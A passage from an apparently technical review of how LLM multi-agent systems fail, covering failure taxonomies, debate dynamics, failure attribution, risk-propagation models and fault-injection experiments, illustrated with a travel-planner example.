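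ChatDev wrote a chess program that its reviewer approved after checking only that the code compiled, without running the game or comparing it with the rules of chess. A travel planner would have the same weakness if its checking agent confirmed that every field of a booking form was filled in but never looked up the hotel.

### How far to trust the counts

Cemri and colleagues chose frameworks that differ in purpose and structure, but a different selection of frameworks would have produced different failure frequencies. *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) sorts the failures of three systems into seven types, and no type occurs in all three. Incorrect code makes up 48% of failures in one programming system and 46% in another. The third system, which diagnoses faults in computer services, has no failures of this type. Most of its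 failures are overlooking critical records or querying measurements incorrectly. Someone building a travel planner therefore has to count the failures in that planner's own traces.

MAST also leaves out many of the problems that arise around the agents. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) collects problems that developers reported on the code-sharing site GitHub while building and maintaining agent systems. Of these problems, 63% belong to types that MAST doesn't include, although MAST divides coordination failures into more specific types.

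MAST's traces also cannot contain failures specific to agents with different owners, because its agents share a workspace. When a traveller's planner deals with a hotel's agent, for example, neither can read the other's history. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists failures that arise only in such settings, such as never discovering what another agent can do.

Labels from language models add further uncertainty. *MASIF* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to label implicit failures in 1,828 traces, more than half of them from MAST. Two people audited 45 of the traces and found 21 failures that Gemini had not labelled, in 11 traces. Only five of the 21 appeared in both audits, so human labels are not fully reliable either. *MAESTRO* also found that language models judging the same answers disagreed about the causes of failures.

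A frequent failure may also do little harm. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies MAST to both failed and successful runs. With Google's Gemini-3-Flash, agents repeated steps in 71% of failed runs and 59% of successful ones. They made incorrect checks in 66% of failed runs but only 14% of successful ones, and the gap was similarly wide for two other models. Repeated steps are MAST's most common failure, but incorrect checks are a much better sign that a run failed. Part of the gap in incorrect checks is unavoidable, since any final check that approves a wrong result is incorrect.

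### Debates that end in the wrong answer

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied teams of agents that debate. Each agent first answers alone, then reads the others' answers and may revise its own over several rounds. The researchers ran 7,300 tasks, including medical, financial, ethical and programming questions. Of these, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer, 3,211 of them after more than one round.

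The researchers sorted the failures in these 3,211 debates into six categories: reasoning, communication, consensus, recovery, coordination, and the use of tools and evidence. GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, did most of the labelling. The automatic labels closely matched human ones on a sample of 200 debates.

Recovery failures, such as ignoring a correction, occurred in 94.9% of the failed debates. A high rate is expected, because a debate that ends wrongly has by definition not recovered. A comparison with 500 successful debates is more informative. A language model that labelled errors without access to the outcome found at least one error in 91.2% of the successful debates.

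| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Use of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Agreement before checking ("premature consensus") | 20% | 71% |
| Wrong understanding of the question that persists | 8% | 60% |

Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, but the groups differed in whether the team agreed on the error and kept it. Consensus errors became more common in the second round, just after the agents first read one another's answers.

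The debates also favoured whichever answer had the majority at the start. The initial majority was wrong in 61% of debates, and only a third of those ended with the correct answer. Correct majorities held about nine times in ten. A correct minority changed the group's answer in 5.8% of debates. In another 13.5%, the group reached a false consensus even though some agents had started with the right answer.

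On questions that required facts from several documents, giving agents a search tool cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%, while increasing the team from three agents to seven made no significant difference. Search might help less when the sources are fraudulent. The tests also used freely downloadable models, some very small, and questions with known answers. Pitre and colleagues acknowledge that longer tasks using tools and files may fail in other ways.

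### Warnings one round ahead

If failures develop over several rounds, a monitor might catch them before the final answer. Pitre and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict, after each round, whether a given failure would begin in the next round. The model uses only patterns in the answers, such as how much the agents disagree, how often they change their answers and how much confidence they report, and not the text of the messages.

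In the table, precision is the share of warnings that were correct, and recall is the share of failures that the model warned of in time. The last column gives the accuracy of never issuing a warning.

| Failure | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Accuracy with no warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premature consensus | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| No recovery after disagreement | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
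| No recovery after an "unknown" answer | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.69 |

These numbers do not support the claim in Pitre and colleagues' introduction that recall is very high. Simple rules did reach a recall of up to 0.98, but they triggered warnings in nearly every debate. Only the third kind of failure was predictable enough for a warning to be useful on its own.

The test used 304 debates, half of which ended correctly. In a system that fails less often, a larger share of the warnings would be false, just as most fraud warnings are false when fraud is rare.

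### Failures that risk analysts expected

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) identified six failure modes that can occur among agents controlled by a single organisation. Their paper, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, written for the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, identified these modes by analysis rather than by counting traces. Three of the six now have direct support from traces.

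In a cascading reliability failure, one agent's error spreads through the system. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of forecasting agents in which later agents gave a confident probability without checking whether earlier ones had found any real evidence. Communication failures between agents are also well documented, as when the phone agent did not mention the username. Agents also tend to reinforce one another's errors, which is called conformity bias. Pitre and colleagues counted cases in which minorities were suppressed, and the forecasting study includes one in which criticism from other agents eliminated a correct minority view.

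There is less evidence for what Reid and colleagues call deficient theory of mind, where an agent makes wrong assumptions about what another agent knows or wants. The supervisor in the phone example may have made this mistake, but a trace rarely shows what an agent assumed. *ToMAS* (2026) tried to turn MAST's misalignment failures into test questions about another agent's state. It produced only 39 clean questions, even though one framework alone supplied 217 traces.

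Monoculture collapse means that agents built on similar models fail together on the same input. The correlated errors described earlier support this idea, but they were measured in models that answered separately. Traces provide only weak evidence for it. Among the failed debates, teams of identical models had more recovery failures and fewer communication failures than mixed teams.

The remaining mode, mixed motives, is so far supported only by argument. It would occur if a search agent aimed to find the cheapest room, a booking agent aimed to complete as many bookings as possible, and together they bought rooms that nobody should buy. Neither MAST nor the debate taxonomy has a category for this, and the agents in both collections worked on shared tasks. Fraudulent content is also missing. Reid and colleagues exclude adversarial settings, and none of MAST's 14 modes describes an agent deceived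 by a false listing.

### Finding the agent and the step at fault

To repair a planner, its builder needs to know which agent caused a failure and at which step. Researchers call identifying them failure attribution. In the earlier example, where the summary omits "non-refundable", either a correct summary or a check of the hotel's own page before paying would have prevented the loss. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the step at fault as the earliest one whose error ultimately makes the run fail, which here is the summary.

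*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced the standard test, Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs in which people marked the responsible agent and step. Some runs come from automatically generated teams and others from hand-built systems with longer traces. The table shows how often GPT-4o named the right agent and the right step without being given the task's correct answer.

| Method | Generated teams: agent | Generated teams: step | Hand-built: agent | Hand-built: step |
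|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Whole trace at once | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| One step at a time | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| Repeated halving of the trace | 30.1% | 16.6% | 36.2% | 6.9% |

Reading the whole trace identified the agent responsible for the failure about half the time. On the generated teams, all three methods did worse than random guessing at identifying the step where the error occurred. With access to the task's correct answer, the step-by-step method's accuracy on these teams rose to 25.5%, but a planner in live use doesn't have that answer.

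Two later papers, *StepFinder* (June 2026) and *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (October 2026), report higher step accuracy on Who&When for their methods than for the baselines. In the October comparison, however, every method still found the agent at fault much more often than the step. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) also found that, with a small Qwen model, many step predictions for the hand-built systems were more than 30 steps off.

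Part of the difficulty is that a trace records only one course of events, so it cannot show whether the run would have succeeded with a different step. Annotators have to imagine that when they label a failure, and *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that they can reasonably disagree because they have different ideas of what the agents should have done.

A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, contains 12,326 failed runs with a known cause. According to *ReCast* (2026), its builders inserted an error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed. *DeFA* (2026) notes that some of these runs still have several acceptable answers. Inserted errors may also differ from those that agents make on their own.

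### Estimating how much risk an agent inherits

Attribution begins once a run is known to have failed. In *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026) estimate how likely each agent's answer is to be wrong, given the messages it received. Their method, IE-Prop (Interaction-Effect Propagation), allows that an agent may correct a wrong message instead of adopting it.

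The method starts with a score b for the receiving agent, based on that agent's own uncertainty, such as its stated confidence. The score is in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of an error divided by the probability of no error, so that adjustments can simply be added. A trained network then looks at the sender's message and the receiver's reply and produces two adjustments. One, δ₀, applies if the sender was right, and the other, δ₁, if the sender was wrong. Since the sender's correctness is unknown, IE-Prop weights the two by the sender's own estimated risk, r. The receiver's risk is

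σ(b + Σ [(1 − r)·δ₀ + r·δ₁]),

where the sum covers all senders and σ converts log-odds back into a probability. The calculation runs from the first agent to the last, so each agent's estimate feeds into the next.

Suppose a booking agent has b = −1.4, which gives a 20% risk of error before any adjustment for the summary it received. In this example, δ₀ is −0.5 and δ₁ is 2.0 because the agent visibly relied on that summary. If the summarising agent's risk is 30%, the adjustment is 0.7 × (−0.5) + 0.3 × 2.0 = 0.25, and the booking agent's risk rises to 24%. If the summarising agent's risk is 80%, the adjustment is 1.5 and the booking agent's risk is 52%. Had the booking agent rejected the summary and looked up the terms itself, δ₁ could be negative, and a doubtful summary would then lower the booking agent's estimated risk.

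Ganguly and colleagues tested IE-Prop on teams of four agents that answered mathematical, medical and web-based questions. They measured its performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer receives a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance. On average, IE-Prop scored about 0.05 higher than a predictor that uses only the final agent's output. In chains of agents, using only each sender's own uncertainty gave an AUROC of 0.631, and passing risk along from agent to agent raised it to 0.655.

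These gains show that the exchange between agents contains information about errors, but a score of 0.655 still means that a wrong answer is rated less likely to be wrong than a right one about a third of the time. The models were also very small, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. In seven of nine comparisons on question types absent from its training, IE-Prop had no clear advantage over PropUQ-MAS, an existing method that needs no training. IE-Prop also needs the receiver's reply, so it could stop a bad payment only if the booking agent first drafted the payment and waited for the score.

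### Whether better models will remove these failures

Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better language models will not be enough to eliminate the failures in MAST. They compare a team of agents to an organisation, which can fail because of its structure even when all its members are competent. They also tried to repair some systems with clearer role descriptions and a different structure. ChatDev's success rate rose by up to 15.6 percentage points but remained low. This shows that simple redesigns are insufficient, but not how much a better model would have achieved.

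In a later analysis with IBM, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (December 2025) applied MAST to agents that used newer models to diagnose outages in computer systems. Traces from Gemini-3-Flash contained 2.6 failure modes on average, typically around a single bottleneck. Traces from GPT-OSS-120B, a freely downloadable OpenAI model, contained 5.3, because one small mismatch between reasoning and action tended to set off others. The choice of model clearly matters, most of all for how far an error spreads within a run.

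Incorrect verification was still almost universal. The team recommends fixing this outside the language model, so that an agent cannot close a case until a tool confirms, for example, that the alert has cleared, and ordinary program code decides when the work is finished.

The conjecture probably holds for only some failures. A more capable model may stop repeating finished steps or forgetting earlier messages. But it still cannot check facts that are missing from its input, and Kim, Garg and colleagues found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors. A proper test would run the same frameworks on the same tasks with old and new models. None of these trace collections includes that comparison with the strongest models of autumn 2026.

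## Experiments that insert faults into working systems

Fault injection can show whether a particular error makes a run fail, which a single trace cannot. Researchers insert an error at a chosen point in a working system and compare the outcome with that of the same task run without the error. Engineers have used this method on computer hardware and networks for decades because many faults are too rare or too dangerous to wait for.

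### Comparing runs with and without a fault

Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, built a tool that inserts faults into existing multi-agent systems. In their simplest example, one agent plans a program and sends the plan to another, which writes the code. Each normal run is paired with a faulty run that uses the same task, prompts and models. The tool records every message, tool call and model call in both runs, and disturbs one of these in the faulty run. If the faulty runs do consistently worse over many pairs, the fault is the cause.

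| Where the fault goes | Available faults |
|---|---|
| Message between agents | Delay, loss, cutting the text short |
| Tool call | Delay, timeout, missing tool, malformed result |
| Call to the language model | Delay, timeout, rate limit, network error, malformed answer |

Comparing one run that has a fault with one that doesn't is weak evidence of the fault's effect, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Seyedghorban and colleagues inserted one-second delays into ChatDev, a simulated software company, on 30 tasks with five runs per condition. Delaying one model call lengthened the run by 48 seconds on average, and delaying one message lengthened it by 59 seconds, though the medians were only 14 and 7 seconds. They interpret this as a small disturbance that cascades through later steps. But a delay does not change the text of any message, and ChatDev's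 runs may vary in length anyway. Comparing fault-free runs would show how much of the extra time is ordinary variation.

Like the contagion experiments, which planted errors, these experiments do not measure how often faults occur in live use. Over 10,000 runs, a fault that hits one run and has a 97% chance of ruining it causes about one failure, while a fault that hits 100 runs and ruins 20% of them causes 20. Builders therefore also need fault rates from live use.

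### One agent that makes mistakes

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, made one agent in a team unreliable and measured how much worse the team performed. They first posted the study in 2024, and its main results come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced. The teams solved programming problems and trick arithmetic questions, translated sentences, and judged which of two chatbot answers was better. All scores run from 0 to 100.

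The researchers created faults either by rewriting an agent's instructions so that it made subtle mistakes, or by altering an unmodified agent's messages before they reached the other agents. By default, the second method altered every message and inserted errors into a fifth of its lines or sentences. The researchers did not warn the other agents about the faults.

The six systems use three structures. In a linear system, each agent passes its work to the next. In a flat system, agents exchange messages in both directions without a leader. In a hierarchical system, an agent with a higher role, such as a judge, works with several others that also exchange messages with each other. The results in the table are averages over both models and both kinds of fault.

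| Structure | Fault-free score | Score with one faulty agent | Drop in points | Share of the score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 61.4 | 37.7 | 23.7 | 39% |
| Flat | 60.9 | 50.4 | 10.5 | 17% |
| Hierarchical | 60.4 | 54.9 | 5.5 | 9% |

Huang and colleagues report the drops as percentages, but they are points on the 100-point scale. The three structures performed almost equally well without faults, so an ordinary test of success rates would not have shown the difference between them with faults.

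They attribute the advantage of hierarchy to a higher-level agent that sees several versions of the answer. In one hierarchical system, two agents debate and a third judges. The faulty agent was a debater, so the judge could still choose the other debater's answer. In the linear systems, the faulty agent wrote the code, and the agents after it had no other version to choose from.

Each structure was represented by only two systems, and the systems also differed in their prompts, roles and number of agents. Huang and colleagues made a more even comparison by giving the arithmetic questions to teams of four agents, organized either as one leader and three workers or with every agent connected to every other. The two kinds of fault lowered the score of the team with a leader by 6 and 8 percentage points, and that of the fully connected team by 8 and 12. The test has 50 questions, so the gaps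 between the two teams are one question for the first kind of fault and two for the second.

Evidence from other models is stronger. With Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, hierarchical systems lost 9 points when the researchers rewrote an agent's instructions, while flat systems lost 38 and linear systems lost 62. When the researchers altered messages instead, hierarchical systems again lost the least, at 21 points, but flat systems lost more (40) than linear ones (35).

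### Which mistakes get through

In programming tasks, spreading errors across more messages did more harm than putting more errors in each message. With GPT-3.5, the average score without faults was 64.7. It fell to 60.6 when 20% of the faulty agent's messages contained errors and 20% of the lines in those messages were wrong. Raising the share of faulty messages to 60% lowered the score to 47.5, while raising the share of wrong lines to 60% lowered it only to 53.8. Other agents notice a message full of errors and ask for a correction.

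Syntax errors also did less harm than semantic errors, where the code runs but does the wrong thing. Self-collaboration, a linear system, uses an external compiler to check whether the code runs. Syntax errors lowered its score only from 76.2 to 75.6, but semantic errors lowered it to 40.9. A travel planner could have the same gap if it rejected a booking with a missing date but accepted one with the wrong date.

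Agents also trusted comments about the code more than the code itself. In one example, an agent found a bug in code without comments but approved the same code when a comment said the bug was already fixed. Huang and colleagues report that such comments could mislead all six systems.

Inserted errors sometimes improved the results. In one run, an agent noticed an inserted mistake and asked for a correction, and the programmer then also fixed an older mistake that nobody had mentioned. An average drop in performance can therefore hide cases where a fault prompted a useful check.

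### Agents that challenge and inspect

Huang and colleagues tested two defences. The Challenger changes every agent's instructions so that the agent can question what it receives. The Inspector is an extra agent that reads all messages and corrects them before they arrive. The table shows the programming scores of Self-collaboration.

| Fault | No defence | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
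| None | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Rewritten instructions | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Altered messages | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

Rewritten instructions lowered Self-collaboration's score on one task by 32.9 points, and the two defences together restored 31.7 of them. The paper's abstract says the defences recover up to 96.4% of the errors, but that figure is the share of the lost score that this one system regained on this one task. The effect is still large, and the defences barely lowered the score when there was no fault.

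The test conditions favoured the inspector, however, because a programming problem contains everything needed to solve it, so the inspector can work out the answer itself. GPT-3.5 also wrote the inserted errors on purpose, so another agent using the same model could probably recognise them. Natural mistakes are harder to catch when the inspector would have made them too, and language models share many such mistakes. An agent that checks travel listings for fraud may also need facts that no message contains.

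### Faults at the top

Hierarchy helps less when the faulty agent is in charge. Huang and colleagues rewrote the instructions of different agents in two programming systems. MetaGPT scored 22.0 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty programmer. Camel scored 25.3 when the fault was in the agent that gives instructions and 29.3 when it was in the agent that follows them. In the contagion experiments, an orchestrator's error also reached far more agents than a worker's.

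In *PEAR*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared planners and executors by replacing their models instead of inserting faults. The planner divides a request into steps, and the executor carries them out with tools. The 84 tasks covered banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack, and each team attempted each one five times.

With Google's Gemini-2.0-flash as planner, the team completed only about 30% of tasks, even with the stronger Gemini-2.5-flash as executor. With Gemini-2.5-pro as planner and Gemini-2.0-flash as executor, it completed about 50%. The comparison is slightly uneven because the stronger model was Gemini-2.5-flash in the first team and Gemini-2.5-pro in the second. OpenAI's models showed a similar pattern. Teams with GPT-5-nano as planner stayed below 60%, while teams with GPT-5 as planner reached about 70% with either GPT-5-mini or GPT-5-nano as executor.

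Dong and colleagues also removed the agents' records of earlier steps. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini completed 85% of tasks when both agents kept a record, 87% when only the planner did, and 70% when neither did. A planner without a record of earlier steps cannot adjust the remaining ones, and a capable executor does not make up for that. With Gemini-2.5-pro and Gemini-2.5-flash, the executor's record also mattered. They completed 58% of tasks with only the planner's record and 68% with both.

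A good agent at the centre can also correct the others. In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) arranged seven agents in a star, in which every outer agent exchanges messages only with the central one. Six of the seven were faulty agents, run on weaker models such as GPT-3.5. The agents' final answers to safety questions were right 94% of the time when the one good agent was at the centre, compared with 34% when it was on the outside. On school mathematics, the figures were 87% and 74%. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only ten questions per subject, and the researchers had chosen questions on which strong and weak models differed.

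For a travel planner, these results suggest using the strongest model for the orchestrator and testing that agent most thoroughly. A weak executor can still do serious harm if it makes the payment, because a wrong transfer may cost the traveller the whole budget, even though it counts as only one failed task in PEAR.

### Lost and damaged messages

A team of agents can fail because a message between them is lost or damaged, even if every agent does its own job correctly. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, tested such faults in more than 29,000 runs across 100 tasks. The tasks came from a shopping site, a shop's administration pages, a discussion forum, software repair and office work. The agents ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B or Qwen3.5-9B. Zhou and colleagues also mention other fault-injection frameworks, including MAS-FIRE (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026),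 which places communication faults in a broader classification of faults in multi-agent systems, and AgentChaos, which alters the language models' responses.

In the sequential workflow, a planner sends a request to a worker, the worker gathers evidence, a verifier checks it, and a decision agent gives the final answer. In the flat workflow, the worker also sends a copy of the evidence directly to the decision agent. In the hierarchical workflow, a supervisor sends the request to a single worker, then checks the evidence and decides.

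In the main experiment, a program between the agents either removed the request to the worker or interfered with the evidence the worker sent. It removed the evidence, delayed it past a deadline, replaced it with an old copy, left out parts of it or changed its content. In fault-free runs, the same program passed messages on unchanged. Each combination of task, workflow, model and fault ran three times, and 15,882 faults reached their target.

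| Workflow | Success with a fault | Failure rate where the matching fault-free run succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 3.3% | 96.5–97.2% |
| Hierarchical | 3.2% | 96.5–97.2% |
| Flat | 53.0% | 36.8–61.6% |

The last column gives the range over the three models, with the sequential and hierarchical workflows combined. It includes only cases that the system solved without the fault, so the fault-free success rate is 100%. Selecting cases this way overstates the harm somewhat, because a system that solves a task half the time may fail on the second attempt by chance. But chance failures are unlikely to explain a gap this wide between workflows.

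The choice of faults is much more important. All but one of the faults in the main experiment hit the evidence on its way from the worker, where the flat workflow has a second route, and the program always left the copy on that route intact. The flat workflow succeeded 66.5 percentage points more often than the sequential one when the message with the evidence disappeared, but the difference was less than 0.7 points when the request to the worker or the result of a tool call disappeared. So the 53% measures how well a second route works for faults it can bypass, and a different mix of faults would give a different figure.

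The scoring rule also makes failure more likely. For some tasks, the final answer had to be correct and rest on the expected evidence. In one forum task, the answer matched the answer key, but the run counted as a failure because the verifier had accepted evidence with three fields missing. This standard is sensible for a high-stakes planner, since a lucky guess about a refund policy does not justify a payment. But the failure rates are not comparable with those from tests that check only the answer.

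### Faults that nobody notices

Zhou and colleagues had complete records of how the system handled the fault for 8,335 failures. Of these, 20.7% were silent.

| Fault | Silent share of failures |
|---|---|
| Parts of the evidence missing | 76.2% |
| Evidence changed | 26.3% |
| Old copy of the evidence | 10.0% |
| Request to the worker lost | 2.3% |
| Evidence lost or too late | 0% |

A missing message stops the work, but agents can mistake an incomplete message for a complete one, as with the summary that omits "non-refundable". The overall figure of 20.7% depends on how often the researchers inserted each type of fault. The share of silent failures would be much higher in a system whose messages often arrive incomplete but rarely disappear.

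A second route mainly prevents visible failures. In a matched comparison, the sequential workflow failed in 94.6% of runs and the flat one in 32.1%. Silent failures, in which the user receives a wrong result without warning, fell only from 17.6% to 16.6% of runs and made up about half of the flat workflow's failures.

### When the system can recover the information

Lost information does less harm if the system can obtain it again. On the shop administration tasks, agents repeatedly open pages and read tables. In 110 runs with DeepSeek, the program removed one of these results. The worker later received another table in 82 of these runs, and 74 of those succeeded. All 28 runs without a later table failed. When the fault removed the finished evidence at the end, no agent went back to the site, and every sequential and hierarchical run failed.

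Changing the model helped very little. In 1,408 faulty cases that the researchers ran with every combination of model and workflow, switching to another model turned 0.2% to 4.5% of failures into successes, compared with 19.3% to 27.0% for switching to the flat workflow. The comparison included none of the strongest models of 2026. A better model might notice the gap and ask again, if the workflow allows it.

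Zhou and colleagues also tested defences for particular faults. Resending lost requests and ignoring duplicates raised success from 0% to 100% when messages were lost or duplicated. When evidence was incomplete, checking it for the required content and fetching it again raised success from 56% to 100%. Neither defence repaired the failures that the other repaired. Checking first also saved work, because the system contacted the source again only when the evidence failed the check.

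These repairs worked only while an undamaged source remained. The table shows successful runs out of 18 before and after the researchers added both defences.

| What the fault corrupts | Sequential | Flat |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first delivery of evidence | 0 → 18 | 18 → 18 |
| The first delivery and the repeated ones | 0 → 0 | 18 → 18 |
| Every route for evidence | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

When evidence has been corrupted, checking the source again can help, but forwarding another copy of the same evidence does not. A travel planner that reopens a fraudulent listing, however, will find the same photographs and terms, so it needs evidence from somewhere else, such as a land registry or a call to the hotel's own telephone number.

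### Why hierarchy succeeds in one study and fails in the other

Hierarchical systems lost the least performance in the experiments by Huang and colleagues but almost always failed in those by Zhou and colleagues. The two groups use "hierarchical" for different designs and test different faults.

| | Huang and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong | One agent makes mistakes | A message disappears or arrives damaged |
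| Hierarchical system | A judge with two debaters, or a team of four agents | One supervisor with one worker |
| What the agent in charge can still use | Other agents' answers and the full text of the problem | Nothing that replaces the worker's evidence |

A judge can overrule a wrong debater because the other debater has worked on the same problem. A supervisor with one worker has no second answer to compare, and its authority over the worker can't restore lost evidence. The flat workflow of Zhou and colleagues is a chain with a second route for evidence, and it did well because of that route. Huang and colleagues use "flat" to mean that agents exchange messages in both directions.

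Whatever a design is called, its builder should therefore check whether another agent can contradict a wrong answer before anyone acts on it, and whether the deciding agent can get the facts by a route that the fault does not affect. For the trip to Oslo, an orchestrator with two search agents passes the first check if both look for hotels independently, but it passes the second only if they use different sources.

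### Predicting how far an error will spread

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measure how each agent reacts to errors and use this to calculate how much the final output will change. Their method, Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents (REPA), avoids inserting faults at every point of a large system, which takes a lot of computation.

REPA starts from pairs of runs, one with a false text and one without it. A language model compares what each agent read and wrote in the two runs and rates the differences from 0 to 1 in four categories: factual errors, invented content, unfaithfulness to sources and irrelevance. Two maps then describe each agent. The first, A, shows how changes in the source and in other agents' messages alter what the agent reads. The second, M, shows how a change in what it reads alters what it writes:

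xᵢₙ = A·f and xₒᵤₜ = M·xᵢₙ.

Here f lists the changes in everything that reaches the agent, while xᵢₙ and xₒᵤₜ are the changes in its input and output. Both maps are tables of numbers because an error can switch category, as when a wrong fact in the input leads to an invented claim in the output. Yu and colleagues estimate both tables by regression and allow no negative entries.

To predict a whole run, they feed each agent's predicted output into the next agent's input. For a chain of three agents and a change z at the start, the predicted change in the final output is

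M₃A₃M₂A₂M₁A₁·z.

Suppose there is a single category and a false listing changes the search agent's input by 0.8 (all numbers here are invented). If M₁ is 0.9, the search agent's output changes by 0.72. The summarising agent reads all of that change (A₂ = 1) and passes on half (M₂ = 0.5), so its output changes by 0.36. If the booking agent reads 80% of that (A₃ = 0.8) and passes on half (M₃ = 0.5), its output changes by about 0.14.

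If the booking agent also opens the false listing itself, and this adds 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 to the change in its input, the total input change rises from 0.29 to 0.77 and the output change from 0.14 to 0.38. REPA adds up the contributions of all routes in a system. When agents exchange messages over several rounds, it treats each turn as a separate step. It can therefore also follow an error that passes down a chain only once, which the growth condition of the contagion model does not cover.

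Because the maps contain no negative numbers, they cannot represent a correct message from one agent cancelling the error in another's. If a judge usually overrules a faulty debater, this appears in the regression only as a weak average response. REPA may therefore work less well when the judge succeeds on some questions and fails on others.

### One agent misled, or all of them

Yu and colleagues tested six workflows with three Qwen models on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. They compared putting a false text in one agent's input with putting it in a shared source, where it reaches every agent that reads that source (common exposure).

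Common exposure lowered accuracy by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points across the six workflows, depending on the model. A false text in one agent's input lowered it by about 2 to 4 points. Some fault-free scores were already low. With the 14-billion-parameter model, a fully connected team fell from 38% to 8% under common exposure, while a team with rounds of feedback fell only from 34% to 28%. The largest model had the highest fault-free accuracy in every configuration, but its teams still lost 21 to 33 points.

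When only one agent reads a false text, the others still have the true one and can disagree. Majority voting is less able to correct the error if the agents share the false text, because they can all be misled in the same way. In these experiments the researchers inserted the shared text themselves, so they could measure the damage.

REPA was good at predicting which conditions would change the output most. The rank correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.83 to 0.85 for the three models, where 1 means a perfect ranking. Estimating the final change directly from the initial one gave only 0.36 to 0.58. REPA predicted the size of the changes much less accurately. Its average error was 0.22 to 0.24, only slightly better than the direct estimate's 0.25 to 0.26. A builder could use REPA to choose which of two designs to test further, but not to estimate how often either will fail,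 because it predicts how much the text will change, not whether the answer will be wrong.

Language models produced these measurements. Yu and colleagues checked their main scoring model, DeepSeek-v4-Pro, against the combined ratings of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. Agreement was 0.87 for factual errors and 0.60 for invented content, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The check used no human ratings, so it cannot reveal mistakes that all three models share. It also does not cover the predictions above, which rely on an earlier scoring method. That method gave the scoring model information about the inserted fault and instructed it not to treat that information as evidence.

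### Finding and repairing the faulty agent

Yu and colleagues used a related calculation to choose which agent to repair. They estimated how much each agent's work had deteriorated and subtracted the part that came from the agents before it. The agent with the largest remainder is the likely source of the fault.

To test this, they replaced the instructions of one or two agents so that these agents replied only that they had no answer. The repair could restore one agent's original instructions. It raised accuracy from 17% to 31%, close to the intact system's 32% (all three figures are midpoints of the reported ranges). In a separate test, the method found the disabled agent 77% of the time, compared with 43% for choosing the agent whose output had changed most.

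An agent that returns no answer is much easier to find than one that returns a plausible but false price. The method also needs a run of the same task without faults for comparison. A developer can produce one in a test, but a traveller's planner does not have one during a live booking.

The estimates can also be used to choose which agent should receive extra documents. Giving retrieved documents to one selected agent raised accuracy by 19 points on average and used 16% more tokens than giving none. The test inserted no errors into the original inputs and took the documents from the question set itself, so it does not show whether retrieval helps when the documents are false.

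The judge in these question-answering experiments also counted a refusal to answer as wrong, so an agent that noticed a contradiction and stopped received the same score as one that believed the false text. In a travel planner, the expected losses from these two agents would be very different. The inserted errors were also small edits, such as a changed name, date or quantity, that left unrelated content intact. A fraudster can make the whole listing consistent and add supporting reviews, leaving no contradiction for the agents to notice.

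## Experiments that compare teams of agents with a single agent

Fault-injection experiments compare a team with the same team with a fault added, so they cannot show whether a team is better than a single agent. A single agent sends no messages that could be lost or mislead another agent, so a team has to perform better to justify that risk. A fair comparison is difficult because teams usually also get more model calls, more search results and more text to reason with.

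### A comparison with equal tools and prompts

Kim and colleagues, from Google and MIT, tested 260 configurations, each combining a set of tasks, a language model and a way of organising the agents. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest being GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They compared a single agent with four team designs: independent agents with an aggregator, a hierarchy, a peer-to-peer group, and a hybrid in which an orchestrator's workers can also message one another. Teams usually had three working agents. All designs had the same tools and task prompts, and the researchers aimed to give them the same total computation.

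The table shows a single agent's average success rate on each set of tasks, and how much higher or lower the best and worst team designs scored relative to it.

| Tasks | Single agent | Best team design | Worst team design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 34.9% | Hierarchy, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | Peer-to-peer, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
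| Office software (Workbench) | 62.9% | Peer-to-peer, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
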